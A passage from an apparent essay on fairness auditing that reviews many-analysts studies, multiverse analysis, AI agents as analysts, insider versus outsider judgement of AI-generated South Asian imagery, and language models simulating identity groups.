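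Two authors can still learn a lot from their disagreements if they treat them as differences between two informed readers. For instance, one might recognise a hair term such as "natural", and the other could then check it. They need a panel only when they want to claim something about a group, such as that most Black women would find the label "human" insulting. In that case, they should choose the panel before they see any ratings, ask its members about relevant beliefs and experiences as well as race and gender, and publish the spread of answers within each group alongside the averages.

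## Do researchers reach different results from the same data?

Even if every rater agreed on how to label the captions, an analyst would still have to decide which records to drop, what to hold constant and which statistical model to fit. In many-analysts studies, researchers give the same data and question to many independent teams and compare their answers to find out how much such decisions matter.

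### Red cards and skin tone

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to analyse the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 men in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs. Every team received the same scores, so the study could not show whether the teams would have rated skin tone differently.

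The teams reported odds ratios, which here compare a player's odds of a red card at the darkest end of the scale with the odds at the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine found no significant effect. Most teams were closer together than the full range suggests, since 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. The highest estimate was also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Still, a reader who saw only one team's result, picked at random, would have had about a three in ten chance of seeing no significant effect.

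The teams' leaders had said beforehand how likely they thought the bias was. Their answers were weakly correlated with their final estimates (0.14). With so few teams, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.25 and 0.49, so the study does not rule out a moderate influence. When the teams submitted their final reports, the leaders' beliefs were more strongly correlated with their estimates (0.43). Silberzahn and colleagues think the leaders had changed their minds to fit their results. Expertise did not explain the spread in estimates either, since the more expert teams disagreed among themselves about as much as the others.

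In their reanalysis, *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argue that the results diverged mainly because the research question was unclear. For example, twenty teams adjusted for a player's position on the field, so they compared darker-skinned and lighter-skinned players in the same position. Nine teams did not, so they compared all darker-skinned players with all lighter-skinned ones. If darker-skinned players more often play in positions that involve hard tackles, the two approaches can give different results and both be right. Auditors face the same ambiguity when they ask whether a hiring program treats women worse than men, because they can compare all applicants or only those with equal experience.

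The fixed protocols that universalists recommend would not have removed the disagreement. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that the teams would still have planned different analyses even if each had registered its plan before seeing the data.

### Immigration and support for social policy

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with 73 teams and a more political question, whether immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. The teams used an international survey on whether governments should provide things such as pensions, health care and housing. They first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then designed their own tests.

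The 71 teams with numerical results submitted 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. The teams also submitted 89 written conclusions, with some teams giving one for each measure of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

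Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common features of the teams and their models, including the researchers' expertise and their attitudes to immigration. The researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the estimates, and the design of the models explained 2.6%, leaving about 95% unexplained. These percentages probably understate how much the researchers mattered, because each team submitted 17.5 models on average, and a team's expertise or politics cannot explain why its own models differ.

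Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the study tested several hypotheses, because it offered two measures of immigration and six kinds of policy. Breznau and Rinke, two of the organisers, answered in *Reply to Engzell* (2023) that they had wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable, not to find the best possible test.

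### Did the teams' politics matter?

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed these data and concluded that the researchers' politics had influenced their results after all. They grouped the 71 teams by whether the researchers had said, before the analysis began, that their country should relax or tighten its immigration laws. In the table, a positive estimate means that immigration raises support for social programmes. The adjusted column accounts for each team's academic disciplines, size, skills and experience.

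| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average peer rating of the team's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Unfavourable | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

The raw gap between favourable and unfavourable teams is 0.033. After adjustment it is 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.15. A gap at the upper end would be large, since the middle 80% of all estimates lay between −0.071 and 0.052. Other participants rated descriptions of the models without knowing which teams they came from, and preferred those of the moderate teams.

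Borjas and Breznau attribute most of the gap to five choices, such as whether to measure immigration as the share of foreign-born residents or as yearly arrivals, and whether to include the survey's 2016 wave. The teams combined these choices in 58 ways, and Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from the models that used each combination. Favourable teams tended to use combinations with higher averages, which accounts for 68% of the adjusted gap.

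That figure is partly circular. Only unfavourable teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages come entirely from those teams' results. Anyone could check the mechanism by running all 58 combinations on the survey data in one standard way and seeing whether the same ones still gave low estimates.

The earlier paper tested the researchers' attitudes together with their modelling choices, and Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect of those attitudes. Their argument is sound in principle. Suppose auditors who distrust a company use longer lists of insulting words and therefore count more insults. Comparing only auditors who use the same list would suggest that distrust makes no difference, because distrust affects the count through the choice of list.

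Researchers dispute whether there was an effect to hide. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) report that the association depends on a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradict the hypothesis. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, each of these teams was alone in its category of disciplines. An analysis that compares teams only within categories has no other team to compare these with, so it drops their results. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding, the effect was no longer significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that they made a coding error and say that nothing in Auspurg and Brüderl's comment warrants a correction.

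Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect of ideology (at p < 0.10) in 88% of 883 versions of the analysis, while Auspurg and Brüderl, as the blog post quotes them, found none in 81 of 84. These figures can't resolve the disagreement because each side chose which versions to count. Even if the disputed coding was legitimate, a result that disappears when four of 71 teams are put back into the analysis is weak evidence.

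Politics may still have had an effect. A comparison of 31 teams with 9 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is slightly larger than the standard deviation between teams, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. The question was also a poor test of political bias. A reader of the blog post commented that libertarians often favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for social programmes. If so, people who agree about immigration may want opposite answers.

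### Programmers and their data

Bias can also enter when engineers build a system. In a field experiment reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them students on a university course, wrote programs to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. They then applied the programs to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. To test for discrimination, the researchers also included pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

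The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data with a realistic flaw, which was that some kinds of people were more likely to be included than others. The second received data without the flaw. The third received the flawed data and a reminder about bias, and the fourth received both of these and a short guide to correcting for bias.

Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data, though the researchers' four-page summary does not give the percentage due to the programmers. The two causes also overlap, since a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers who had it working harder and responding more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide reduced bias for engineers who followed it, but most did not.

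Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment says little about those groups. But engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors. If two programs' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

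σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Suppose, hypothetically, that the correlation between prediction errors is 0.8 for two men and 0.4 for a man and a woman. Averaging the two men's predictions would reduce the error variance by 10%, and averaging the mixed pair's would reduce it by 30%. Cowgill and colleagues did find that averaging across demographic groups improved the predictions. As with coders who do not share a blind spot, different people's errors partly cancel out. Averaging can't remove an error that everybody makes, such as one that comes from training data they all used.

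In Jeong's terms, these results support the benefits of diversity but not the idea that members of disadvantaged groups do better individually. They do not show that gender itself caused the similar errors, since the researchers could randomly assign the data but not the engineers' gender. Men may, for example, have taken more of the same courses.

### Running every combination of choices

One analyst can imitate many by carrying out a multiverse analysis. She lists the defensible options for each decision, runs every combination and reports the spread of results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, brought the method to algorithmic fairness. Their example is a model that uses US census data to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They scored its fairness across racial groups with the equalised odds difference

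max over all pairs of groups g, h of { |TPR_g − TPR_h|, |FPR_g − FPR_h| }

TPR is the share of insured people the model correctly classifies as insured, and FPR is the share of uninsured people it wrongly classifies as insured. A score of 0 means the model's rates are the same for every group, and 1 is the worst possible score.

Simson and colleagues varied nine decisions about how to build the model, including whether to drop race as a predictor and how to group ages. The 61,440 possible combinations produced fairness scores across the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy was only weakly related to fairness, so a developer could often have chosen a fairer model without losing much accuracy. How the data were split into training and test sets, a technical decision that few people would think of as ethical, had the most influence and by itself explained 37.5% of the variance in fairness. Its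 interaction with the cutoff for classifying someone as insured explained another 31%.

Simson and colleagues then varied only how they evaluated each model. They could compare white people with everyone else or all racial groups separately, keep or exclude small groups, and use all the test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles. That gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.638 when evaluated on everyone, with all groups separate, and a perfect 0 under another evaluation. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing it, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

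The spread probably exaggerates how far reasonable auditors would disagree. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding small groups, but included the option because people do it in practice. Very small groups also make the score unstable. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01% of the data. If a test set contains two insured people from such a category, its TPR can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so one or two people can push the score close to its maximum. An auditor would learn more from a multiverse that left out the options she could not defend and gave a margin of error for each score.

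In later studies that used language models to label text, the direction of an effect was more consistent than its size. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) revisits a trial of a teaching programme for 5,494 schoolchildren and replaces the human essay markers with each of eight language models in turn. With every model's marks, the programme improved the children's writing, but by substantially different amounts. In *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), the choice of algorithm or language model mattered much more than the other decisions, and most effects had the same direction as in the original study. An auditor who uses a language model to flag demeaning captions should therefore repeat the count with several models.

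*Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research showing that fairness scores differ considerably between training runs because of randomness in training, even if the analyst changes nothing. To identify the decisions that matter most, researchers often fit a second statistical model to the results of the multiverse. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that the resulting ranking can be wrong if that model fits badly.

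The auditor of the sari captions could run a small multiverse analysis by hand. Two word lists, three baselines (white gowns, kilts and captions written by people) and two ways of sampling photographs would give her twelve results to report instead of one. But a multiverse analysis, like a decision log, contains only the options somebody thought of, so her background could still affect the analysis by shaping which options are included.

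### AI agents as analysts

Researchers have recently begun to use AI agents as analysts, which makes it easy to repeat an analysis hundreds of times. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, including the red-card data. Separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the spread was comparable to that in studies of human analysts, although 86% of the reports passed another AI's check of their methods.

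The organisers of such a study can also change the analyst and keep everything else the same. When they gave the agents a different persona or language model, the results shifted systematically, even among analyses that had passed the check. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of human teams, where differences in politics and training are hard to separate. But a persona is an instruction that can directly change how the agent approaches the task. The result shows that an analyst's outlook can change a finding while the methods remain acceptable, but not how much the outlooks of real researchers do so.

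*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents that analysed the same New York Stock Exchange data. When asked about the trend in trading volume, agents that measured it in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. As with the red cards, they had answered different questions. One such choice explained up to 95% of the variance between agents, far more than Breznau and colleagues could explain for human teams. The language model behind an agent strongly influenced its choice. When measuring market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet model used one family of statistics, and all of those running on its Opus model used another.

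Written reviews by other AIs left the spread of the AI agents' results almost unchanged. The spread shrank sharply after the agents saw the five highest-rated papers, because they imitated those papers. Someone who saw only the final reports would think that many analysts had independently confirmed the same result.

AI agents may also miss some options. Human researchers had proposed some ways of analysing the stock market data that none of the agents suggested. Lists drawn up by people can also miss options that agents use. *ForkSCOPE* notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the agents' work in the earlier study did not fit the categories that study's researchers had prepared.

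### How to test whether identity matters

As with raters, analysts' results can differ widely even if identity has no effect. If women had led half the red-card teams and men the other half, and both halves had produced the same range of odds ratios, knowing a leader's gender would not have helped predict the team's result. To show that identity matters, researchers have to compare results between groups of analysts.

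The simplest design would be a many-analysts study with large numbers of women and men, or of people from two countries, each working alone. The organisers would state the question precisely, so that everyone answered the same one, and register the comparison in advance. They would recruit both groups from the same degree programmes, because otherwise a difference in training could look like an effect of gender. They should not adjust for the analysts' modelling choices, for the reason Borjas and Breznau give.

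Even this design cannot fully separate identity from everything that goes with it, because organisers can't randomly assign people a gender. They can, however, randomly assign what the data appear to show. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed a paper about students who had occupied a campus building. The paper had two versions, identical except that the activists had better well-being than other students in one and worse in the other. Left-leaning psychologists gave higher ratings to the version in which the activists had better well-being.

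The same idea would work for analysts. Researchers could take the scores that a hiring program gave to two groups of applicants and label the lower-scoring group "women" in half the copies of the data and "men" in the other half. Suppose female analysts report an average gap of 12 points when the label is "women" and 9 when it is "men", while male analysts report 10 points either way. The label "women" raises the reported gap by 12 − 9 = 3 points among female analysts and by 10 − 10 = 0 points among male analysts, and the difference between these, 3 points, is the effect of having one's own group at a disadvantage. If women tended to choose methods that produce larger gaps whatever the label, both of their averages would rise equally and the tendency would cancel out.

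Such an experiment would show whether analysts favour their own group, but not whether the women or the men came closer to the truth. To learn that, the organisers would have to build a gap of known size into the data. They would also need about 500 participants, roughly three times as many as in the immigration study, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the standard deviation between analysts.

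## Do members of a group see harms that outsiders miss?

Unlike teams in a many-analysts study, who are given a question, an auditor has to find her own. She will not count how often the word "costume" appears in a model's outputs, for example, unless somebody first notices it. Many researchers expect members of the group concerned to notice such things first. Average ratings cannot show whether these researchers are right, because a group that flags more outputs may simply be stricter.

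### An older dispute

Social scientists debated this question long before algorithms were audited. In *Insiders and Outsiders*, Merton (1972) observed that when social conflict deepens, groups tend to claim that their members have special or exclusive access to some kinds of knowledge. He called this the Insider doctrine, and his main example was the call for a "black social science". The Outsider doctrine holds that strangers understand a group better because they are detached from it. Merton found both inadequate because they sort people by a single status, while everyone has several at once. For example, if only Indians could judge pictures of Indian brides, then by the same reasoning only Marathi people could judge a Marathi sari, and only those of the right caste and generation. He ended by considering what insiders and outsiders can produce by exchanging ideas.

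The anthropologist Kirin Narayan (1993), in *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?*, doubted that anyone stays an insider or an outsider for long. Her father was Indian and her mother German-American, and she grew up in Bombay, so other anthropologists saw her as a "native" when she studied India. But in the Himalayan foothills, the women she worked with introduced her sometimes as a local, sometimes as a city dweller from Bombay and, at weddings, as a guest from America. M. N. Srinivas, a Brahman who was born and raised in India and studied at Oxford, had similar experiences when he lived in a village in southern India. The headman told him off for shaving after a ritual bath instead of before it, and the villagers kept quarrels about sex and money from him.

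Narayan also recalls knowing as a child not to touch the Brahman cook while he served food, though she could not have explained the rule in terms of "purity and pollution", a phrase she learned later as a scholar. Outsiders can become partial insiders. Paul Stoller, who kept returning to the Songhay people of Niger, found on later visits that some of his earlier interpretations were mistaken. An auditor should therefore ask what a particular reader knows about saris and captions, and how she learned it, before calling her an insider. *Denaturalizing Ethnographic Epistemology* adds that treating "native" expertise as the answer to white domination leaves the opposition between white and "native" largely intact.

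### What would show an advantage

As with standpoint theory's predictions, insiders have an advantage only if they find harms that comparable outsiders miss and there is evidence for those harms beyond the insiders' own judgment. That evidence could come from an independent check or from outsiders who agree after hearing the explanation.

Suppose eight women who married in saris and eight people who have never worn one read the same 200 captions. The women list 30 problems and the outsiders list 20, with 12 on both lists. An independent check confirms all 12 shared problems. If it also confirms 15 of the 18 that only the women listed and 2 of the 8 that only the outsiders listed, the women found 27 of the 29 real problems and the outsiders found 14. If it instead confirms 4 of the women's 18 and 7 of the outsiders' 8, the outsiders did better despite their shorter list, finding 19 of the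 23 real problems while the women found 16.

A fair comparison also needs the same number of readers in each group. If each outsider has a 20% chance of noticing a problem, and they read separately, at least one of eight will notice it 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). When a panel of insiders finds something that one outside auditor missed, the reason may simply be that the panel had more readers.

Outsiders may accept an insider's explanation of a harm out of politeness or fear of appearing prejudiced, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers could test for this by inventing explanations of harm for a few captions that every insider considers harmless. If outsiders accept the invented explanations as readily as the real ones, their agreement means little.

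### Pictures of South Asia

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues asked 36 people with deep knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh to judge AI-generated pictures of those countries. Seventeen were academics and nine worked in cultural fields such as museums and the arts. The participants suggested subjects, which the researchers turned into 120 prompts for four image generators. The participants then discussed in focus groups what the pictures got right and wrong.

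Some of their objections concerned plain errors. For "Heer Ranjha", a famous love story about a couple from rural Punjab, none of the pictures showed the woman, and the man looked like a monarch. Pictures for Bangladeshi Language Day contained Hindi text instead of Bengali, a mistake that anyone who can tell the two scripts apart can confirm.

Other objections concerned pictures that would probably pass a simple accuracy check. All the men in the pictures of a political protest in Pakistan wore shalwar kameez, a long shirt with loose trousers, and most wore prayer caps. Many Pakistani men dress this way, but a participant pointed out that Western clothes are also common. An academic who is Dalit (from the lowest group in the caste hierarchy) noticed that the dancers in pictures for "Indian cultural dancers" performed mainly upper-caste dances. A measure of diversity based on skin tone would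 not have detected this. An auditor of any background could count the clothes or, with some help, the dances, but only if she knew to look for them.

The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it doesn't show what outsiders would have missed. Participants predicted that outsiders would know too little to recognise many of the faults. That may be true, but a European who had read a summary of Heer Ranjha would probably have noticed that the woman was missing.

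The closest comparison comes from Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, who report that participants from an oppressed caste described in depth the demeaning clichés in pictures of Dalits, while other participants did not. This is consistent with an insider advantage, but some of the others may never have reviewed those pictures. Each participant reviewed pictures for only four or five prompts, so the 120 prompts received at most 180 reviews, or one or two each. The researchers also did not recruit systematically by caste, and they suspect that their English-speaking, largely academic sample leaned towards the urban upper class.

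Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh also complained more forcefully than those from India that pictures of "South Asia" looked Indian. The Indian participants knew what Indian clothes look like, so they probably knew enough to recognize the pattern. They may have been less likely to notice a default that matched their own country, or they may have minded it less. If so, the relevant outsiders for an audit are sometimes the people the system treats as normal, even if they know the region well.

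### Thick evaluations

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) proposes using reactions like these to evaluate pictures. The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink reports that somebody closed one eye, and a thick description explains what the wink signalled. On this view, an evaluation is thin if it scores a picture by its similarity to a reference photograph, and thick if it also covers what the picture means to the people it shows.

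The study had 37 participants: 15 from India, 11 from Pakistan and 11 from Sri Lanka. They wrote their own prompts, which combined an identity with a local landmark or event. One prompt was for Punjabi women outside Lahore's Wazir Khan Mosque. Each participant commented on the resulting pictures alone before joining a four-hour workshop. The researchers chose not to define a "good" representation. From the comments and discussions, they identified five things that participants looked for. The last column of the table adds checks that someone without the participants' background could do.

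| What participants judged | Example of an objection | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower, a Sri Lankan landmark, had the wrong shape | Compare the picture with a photograph |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, showed no beaches | Count beaches in a larger sample |
| Specificity | Saris looked northern Indian and not Marathi | Ask several Marathi women, working separately, where the saris come from |
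| Coherence | Women at a press club wore jewellery, though women go there to protest | Look at news photographs of protests there |
| Connotation | Beards on all the men evoked Western stereotypes of Pakistanis | Ask Western viewers what the pictures suggest to them |

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues suggest that thin methods suit the first row of the table and that the other rows may need thick ones, though they say this still needs testing. The table suggests a different division, between finding a fault and confirming it. The participants' knowledge was most useful for finding faults. Once a participant had said that the beaches were missing, a counting program could measure how often they were missing.

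The last row contains a claim about how Westerners see Pakistanis. Pakistanis may know this well from films and travel, but Westerners are the insiders here. If Western viewers shown the pictures drew no conclusions from the beards, the participants would have been wrong about the stereotype, although they could still object that most of the men they know look different.

Participants often could not explain what was wrong with a picture and said things like "there's a vibe". Narayan could not have explained the rule about the cook either, though it was a real rule. This is a problem for the plan to let a community write a definition that anybody can apply, because the definition would leave out whatever the community could not put into words. An auditor could ask several insiders to sort pictures separately, without giving reasons. If they mostly agreed, they would probably be responding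 to something real, but if each picked out different pictures, the "vibe" may be personal.

Participants also thought that outsiders would mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals, and one included himself, saying he would judge pictures of Africa through his own bias. The workshops did not test this prediction. They also differed from standard evaluations in format as well as in who took part. Participants had hours to talk and could raise any subject, while crowdworkers usually fill in a fixed scale. To separate the effect of group membership from that of format, researchers would need four groups: insiders and outsiders in workshops, and insiders and outsiders using the scale. If outsiders in a workshop found most of the harms that insiders did, open discussion would account for much of what the workshops found.

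### When insiders disagree

The two studies also show how much people from one country can differ. A participant from Skardu, in northern Pakistan, described celebrating Nauroz, the new year festival, with contests in which people try to break each other's eggs. Another participant had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. People can also be wrong when they generalise about the place they come from. An Indian participant said that women no longer cover their heads even in Punjabi villages, and a survey of villages could confirm or refute the participant's claim.

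Some disagreements were about values. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional dress, saying the pictures should represent the culture and not a small minority. Another answered that every picture showed the same culture and that one in four could show a more modern woman. The first participant had also said that they would not expect to see a crop top in a bazaar, "even though that is very me", so an auditor who knew only how this participant dressed would have misjudged their position.

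More facts would not settle this argument. Suppose 10% of the women in a Pakistani bazaar wear Western clothes. A generator that matched this rate would still show traditional dress in all four of its pictures about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The first participant could call those pictures realistic while the second called them a stereotype, because they would be applying different standards.

What counts as diverse also varies by region. A participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, explained that a headscarf might add diversity to pictures of the West or of India as a whole, but that in pictures of Kashmiri women it only represents the majority. She also wanted those pictures to include Muslim women without headscarves and women of other religions. A metric that rewarded headscarves everywhere would give high scores to Kashmiri pictures that lacked the diversity she wanted.

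A majority reading can completely hide a problem with how caste is depicted. When the prompt was a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, the Dalit academic recognised the celebration in the pictures as an upper-caste one. Annotators for one benchmark of cultural knowledge were asked for answers that most of their group would accept. Under that rule, the scene would count as correct if most Indian annotators recognised it as Diwali. Researchers therefore need to attribute an emic reading to a more specific group than "Indians", such as Dalit academics or women in one Punjabi village, and even these groups may be divided.

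Narayan quotes the anthropologist Jacques Maquet, who argued in 1964 that knowledge from one position can be objective even though it is partial, and that it stops being objective when someone takes the part for the whole. The woman who recognised an upper-caste Diwali and a neighbour who saw an ordinary Diwali could both be reporting accurately. An auditor who published either report as "the Indian view" would be taking the part for the whole.

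Members of a group who live abroad may notice different harms from those who live at home. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues accepted participants from the diaspora, and one Bangladeshi worried that people who grow up elsewhere become less able to tell Bangladeshi culture from Indian. But they may know better how foreigners read the pictures. For the caption "a woman in a red costume", a bride in Leicester could be a better judge of the word "costume" than a bride in Pune, who could be a better judge of the sari.

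### Users and carers as auditors

In participatory audits, researchers ask people who use a system or are affected by it to set the standards for judging it. These people need not belong to a particular social group. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, recruited 21 people through posters and mailing lists at a university to examine a search engine built for the study. Participants compared two ways of ranking Wikipedia articles, one that matched keywords and one that used a language model to judge relevance. They also examined a ranking that the researchers had secretly manipulated.

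The participants raised concerns that standard measures of relevance do not cover, including effects on what people believe and on how groups are represented. But they came to trust the more sophisticated ranker because its results seemed good. Rezk and colleagues report that this trust made them less critical, so they missed manipulations, which suggests that experience of a system can make some faults harder to see.

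The planted manipulation is the most useful part of the design for testing whether insiders see harms that outsiders miss, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Someone could do the same with pictures by replacing Bengali text with Hindi or giving a Marathi bride a sari from another region, then showing the pictures to insiders and outsiders. The method works for factual errors, but it cannot settle whether a caption is demeaning, because researchers would have to decide what counts as demeaning before they could plant an example.

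A workshop in Sydney shows that what researchers hear can depend on which insiders they ask. For *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2022), Robertson, Magee and Soldatić asked 17 parents who had migrated from East Asia to imagine technology that would help them care for their autistic adult children. Earlier groups, made up mostly of white service providers, had said they feared that AI would take jobs and remove the human element from care. The researchers expected the parents to be anxious too, but every group of parents designed a helpful robot. One was modelled on Doraemon, a robot cat from a Japanese comic. The researcher leading the session recognised the picture but did not know the name or the story until a Japanese father explained that everyone in Japan had grown up wanting one.

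The father knew something the researcher didn't, and she could understand it as soon as he told her. The contrast between the groups is harder to interpret. The parents differed from the providers in ethnicity, but they were also unpaid carers who would have welcomed help and had no job to lose to a robot. Robertson and colleagues had also asked them to design something useful, which invites hopeful answers.

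The robot was meant for the parents' children, who did not design it. The father wanted it to stop his daughter's dangerous actions and interpret her speech, but she might have wanted other things. Carers have first-hand experience of caring for autistic people but are outsiders to autism itself. In past disagreements, many autistic people have asked for accommodation and less stigma, while relatives and carers have pressed for medical treatment.

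### Language models in place of members

Workshops are slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies ask a language model to answer as if it belonged to the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether such answers resemble what members say about themselves or what outsiders say when imitating members. Unlike the studies of South Asian pictures, this study included a group of outsiders. It had 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability.

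For each identity, the researchers collected about 100 answers to a question from members, 100 from people imitating members, and 100 from each of four models, including GPT-4. They compared the answers in six ways. In one, software turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance from the model's answers to a set of human answers is then

d = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(mᵢ, hⱼ)]

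where mᵢ is the i-th of the model's n answers and hⱼ is the j-th human answer. In words, one finds the most similar human answer to each of the model's answers, then averages the distances. If d is smaller for the imitators than for the members, the model sounds more like an outsider. The researchers first removed words that named the identity, so that these could not decide the result.

The table shows how often the models were significantly closer to the imitators. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about what it is like to have the identity, and 48 for the two political questions together.

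| Identity the model was told to adopt | Closer to imitators, out of 24 (own life) | Closer to imitators, out of 48 (politics) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |

On politics, the models also sounded more like imitators in just over half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. The six measures overlap, so these comparisons are not independent evidence. But one of GPT-4's answers is a clear example of what the measures detected. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it explained that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border", which a blind person is unlikely to mention first when giving their views on immigration.

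Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace the problem to training data. Internet text rarely records who wrote it, so a model learns about "a blind person" from passages that use such words, many of them written by sighted people. The explanation also fits the result for white people, who rarely mention being white, so others write much of the text about whiteness. Replacing the label "Black man" with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, brought the model's answers closer to those of Black participants in most cases. This is what one would expect if names are linked to authors more often than labels are.

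The models also gave more uniform answers than people did on nearly every measure. When answering as non-binary people, they often wrote that others ignored their pronouns, while one actual participant described using both "he" and "they". In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five points on a rating scale. That figure may slightly understate the models' variety, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers and may have avoided the extremes. The measures based on wording and meaning do not have this weakness, and they also show less variety in the models' answers. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting did not solve the problem, because its sentences turned into nonsense before they became as varied in meaning as the human answers.

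A simulated panel would therefore be worst at showing the disagreements that the South Asian workshops revealed. An auditor who asked such a model 100 times to answer as an Indian woman judging a Diwali picture might get 100 versions of the majority view, which she could easily mistake for consensus.

However, when Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also asked people and models only to judge whether three messages were toxic, they found no sign that the models sounded like imitators, because changing the identity made very little difference to the answers. That is reassuring for routine labelling, which they consider permissible in some cases, but telling a model to judge "as a Black person" may add little to its ordinary judgement. Similarly, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that giving models a rater's demographic profile barely improved their predictions of that rater's verdicts.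 A model's ordinary judgement also need not be neutral, as the comparison of Perspective API with raters who held racist beliefs suggested.

The four models date from the summer of 2023, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models mainly to predict text from the internet, but they make no claim about models trained in other ways. An auditor who wants a current model to judge captions of saris could repeat their comparison on a small scale. She would collect verdicts and reasons from 50 women who married in saris, 50 people guessing what such women would say, and the model. She should choose captions on which the women and the guessers differ, because where they agree, the comparison can't show which group the model is closer to.

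## How social hierarchy affects which audit findings are made and believed

A woman who sees a model label her wedding sari a costume may have noticed a harm. The harm becomes an audit finding only if someone with time and data investigates it, and the finding has little effect unless other people believe it. Money, institutions and status influence both steps. They also influence who gets studied, because researchers can usually reach someone like her more easily than the company that built the model.

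### Who gets to ask

Most fairness research uses data about people in the United States. *WEIRD FAccTs* examined the 128 papers from the 2018 to 2022 FAccT conferences that used data about people and made clear where those people lived. In 84% of them, all the people in the data came from Western countries, and in 63%, all came from the United States. Only nine studied exclusively non-Western people.

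One reason is that researchers reuse the same datasets. Seventy per cent of the papers used only existing data. Twenty-three used Adult, which comes from the US census, and 21 used records of US defendants scored by COMPAS. Adult includes race and sex but not caste or religion, so an auditor cannot use it to test for bias against a caste or religious group.

The paper also reports that 93.6% of all participants were American, but the shares of papers are a better guide because this figure counts each person again whenever another paper uses the same dataset. For example, the 1,000 people in a German credit dataset were counted as 13,000 because 13 papers used it.

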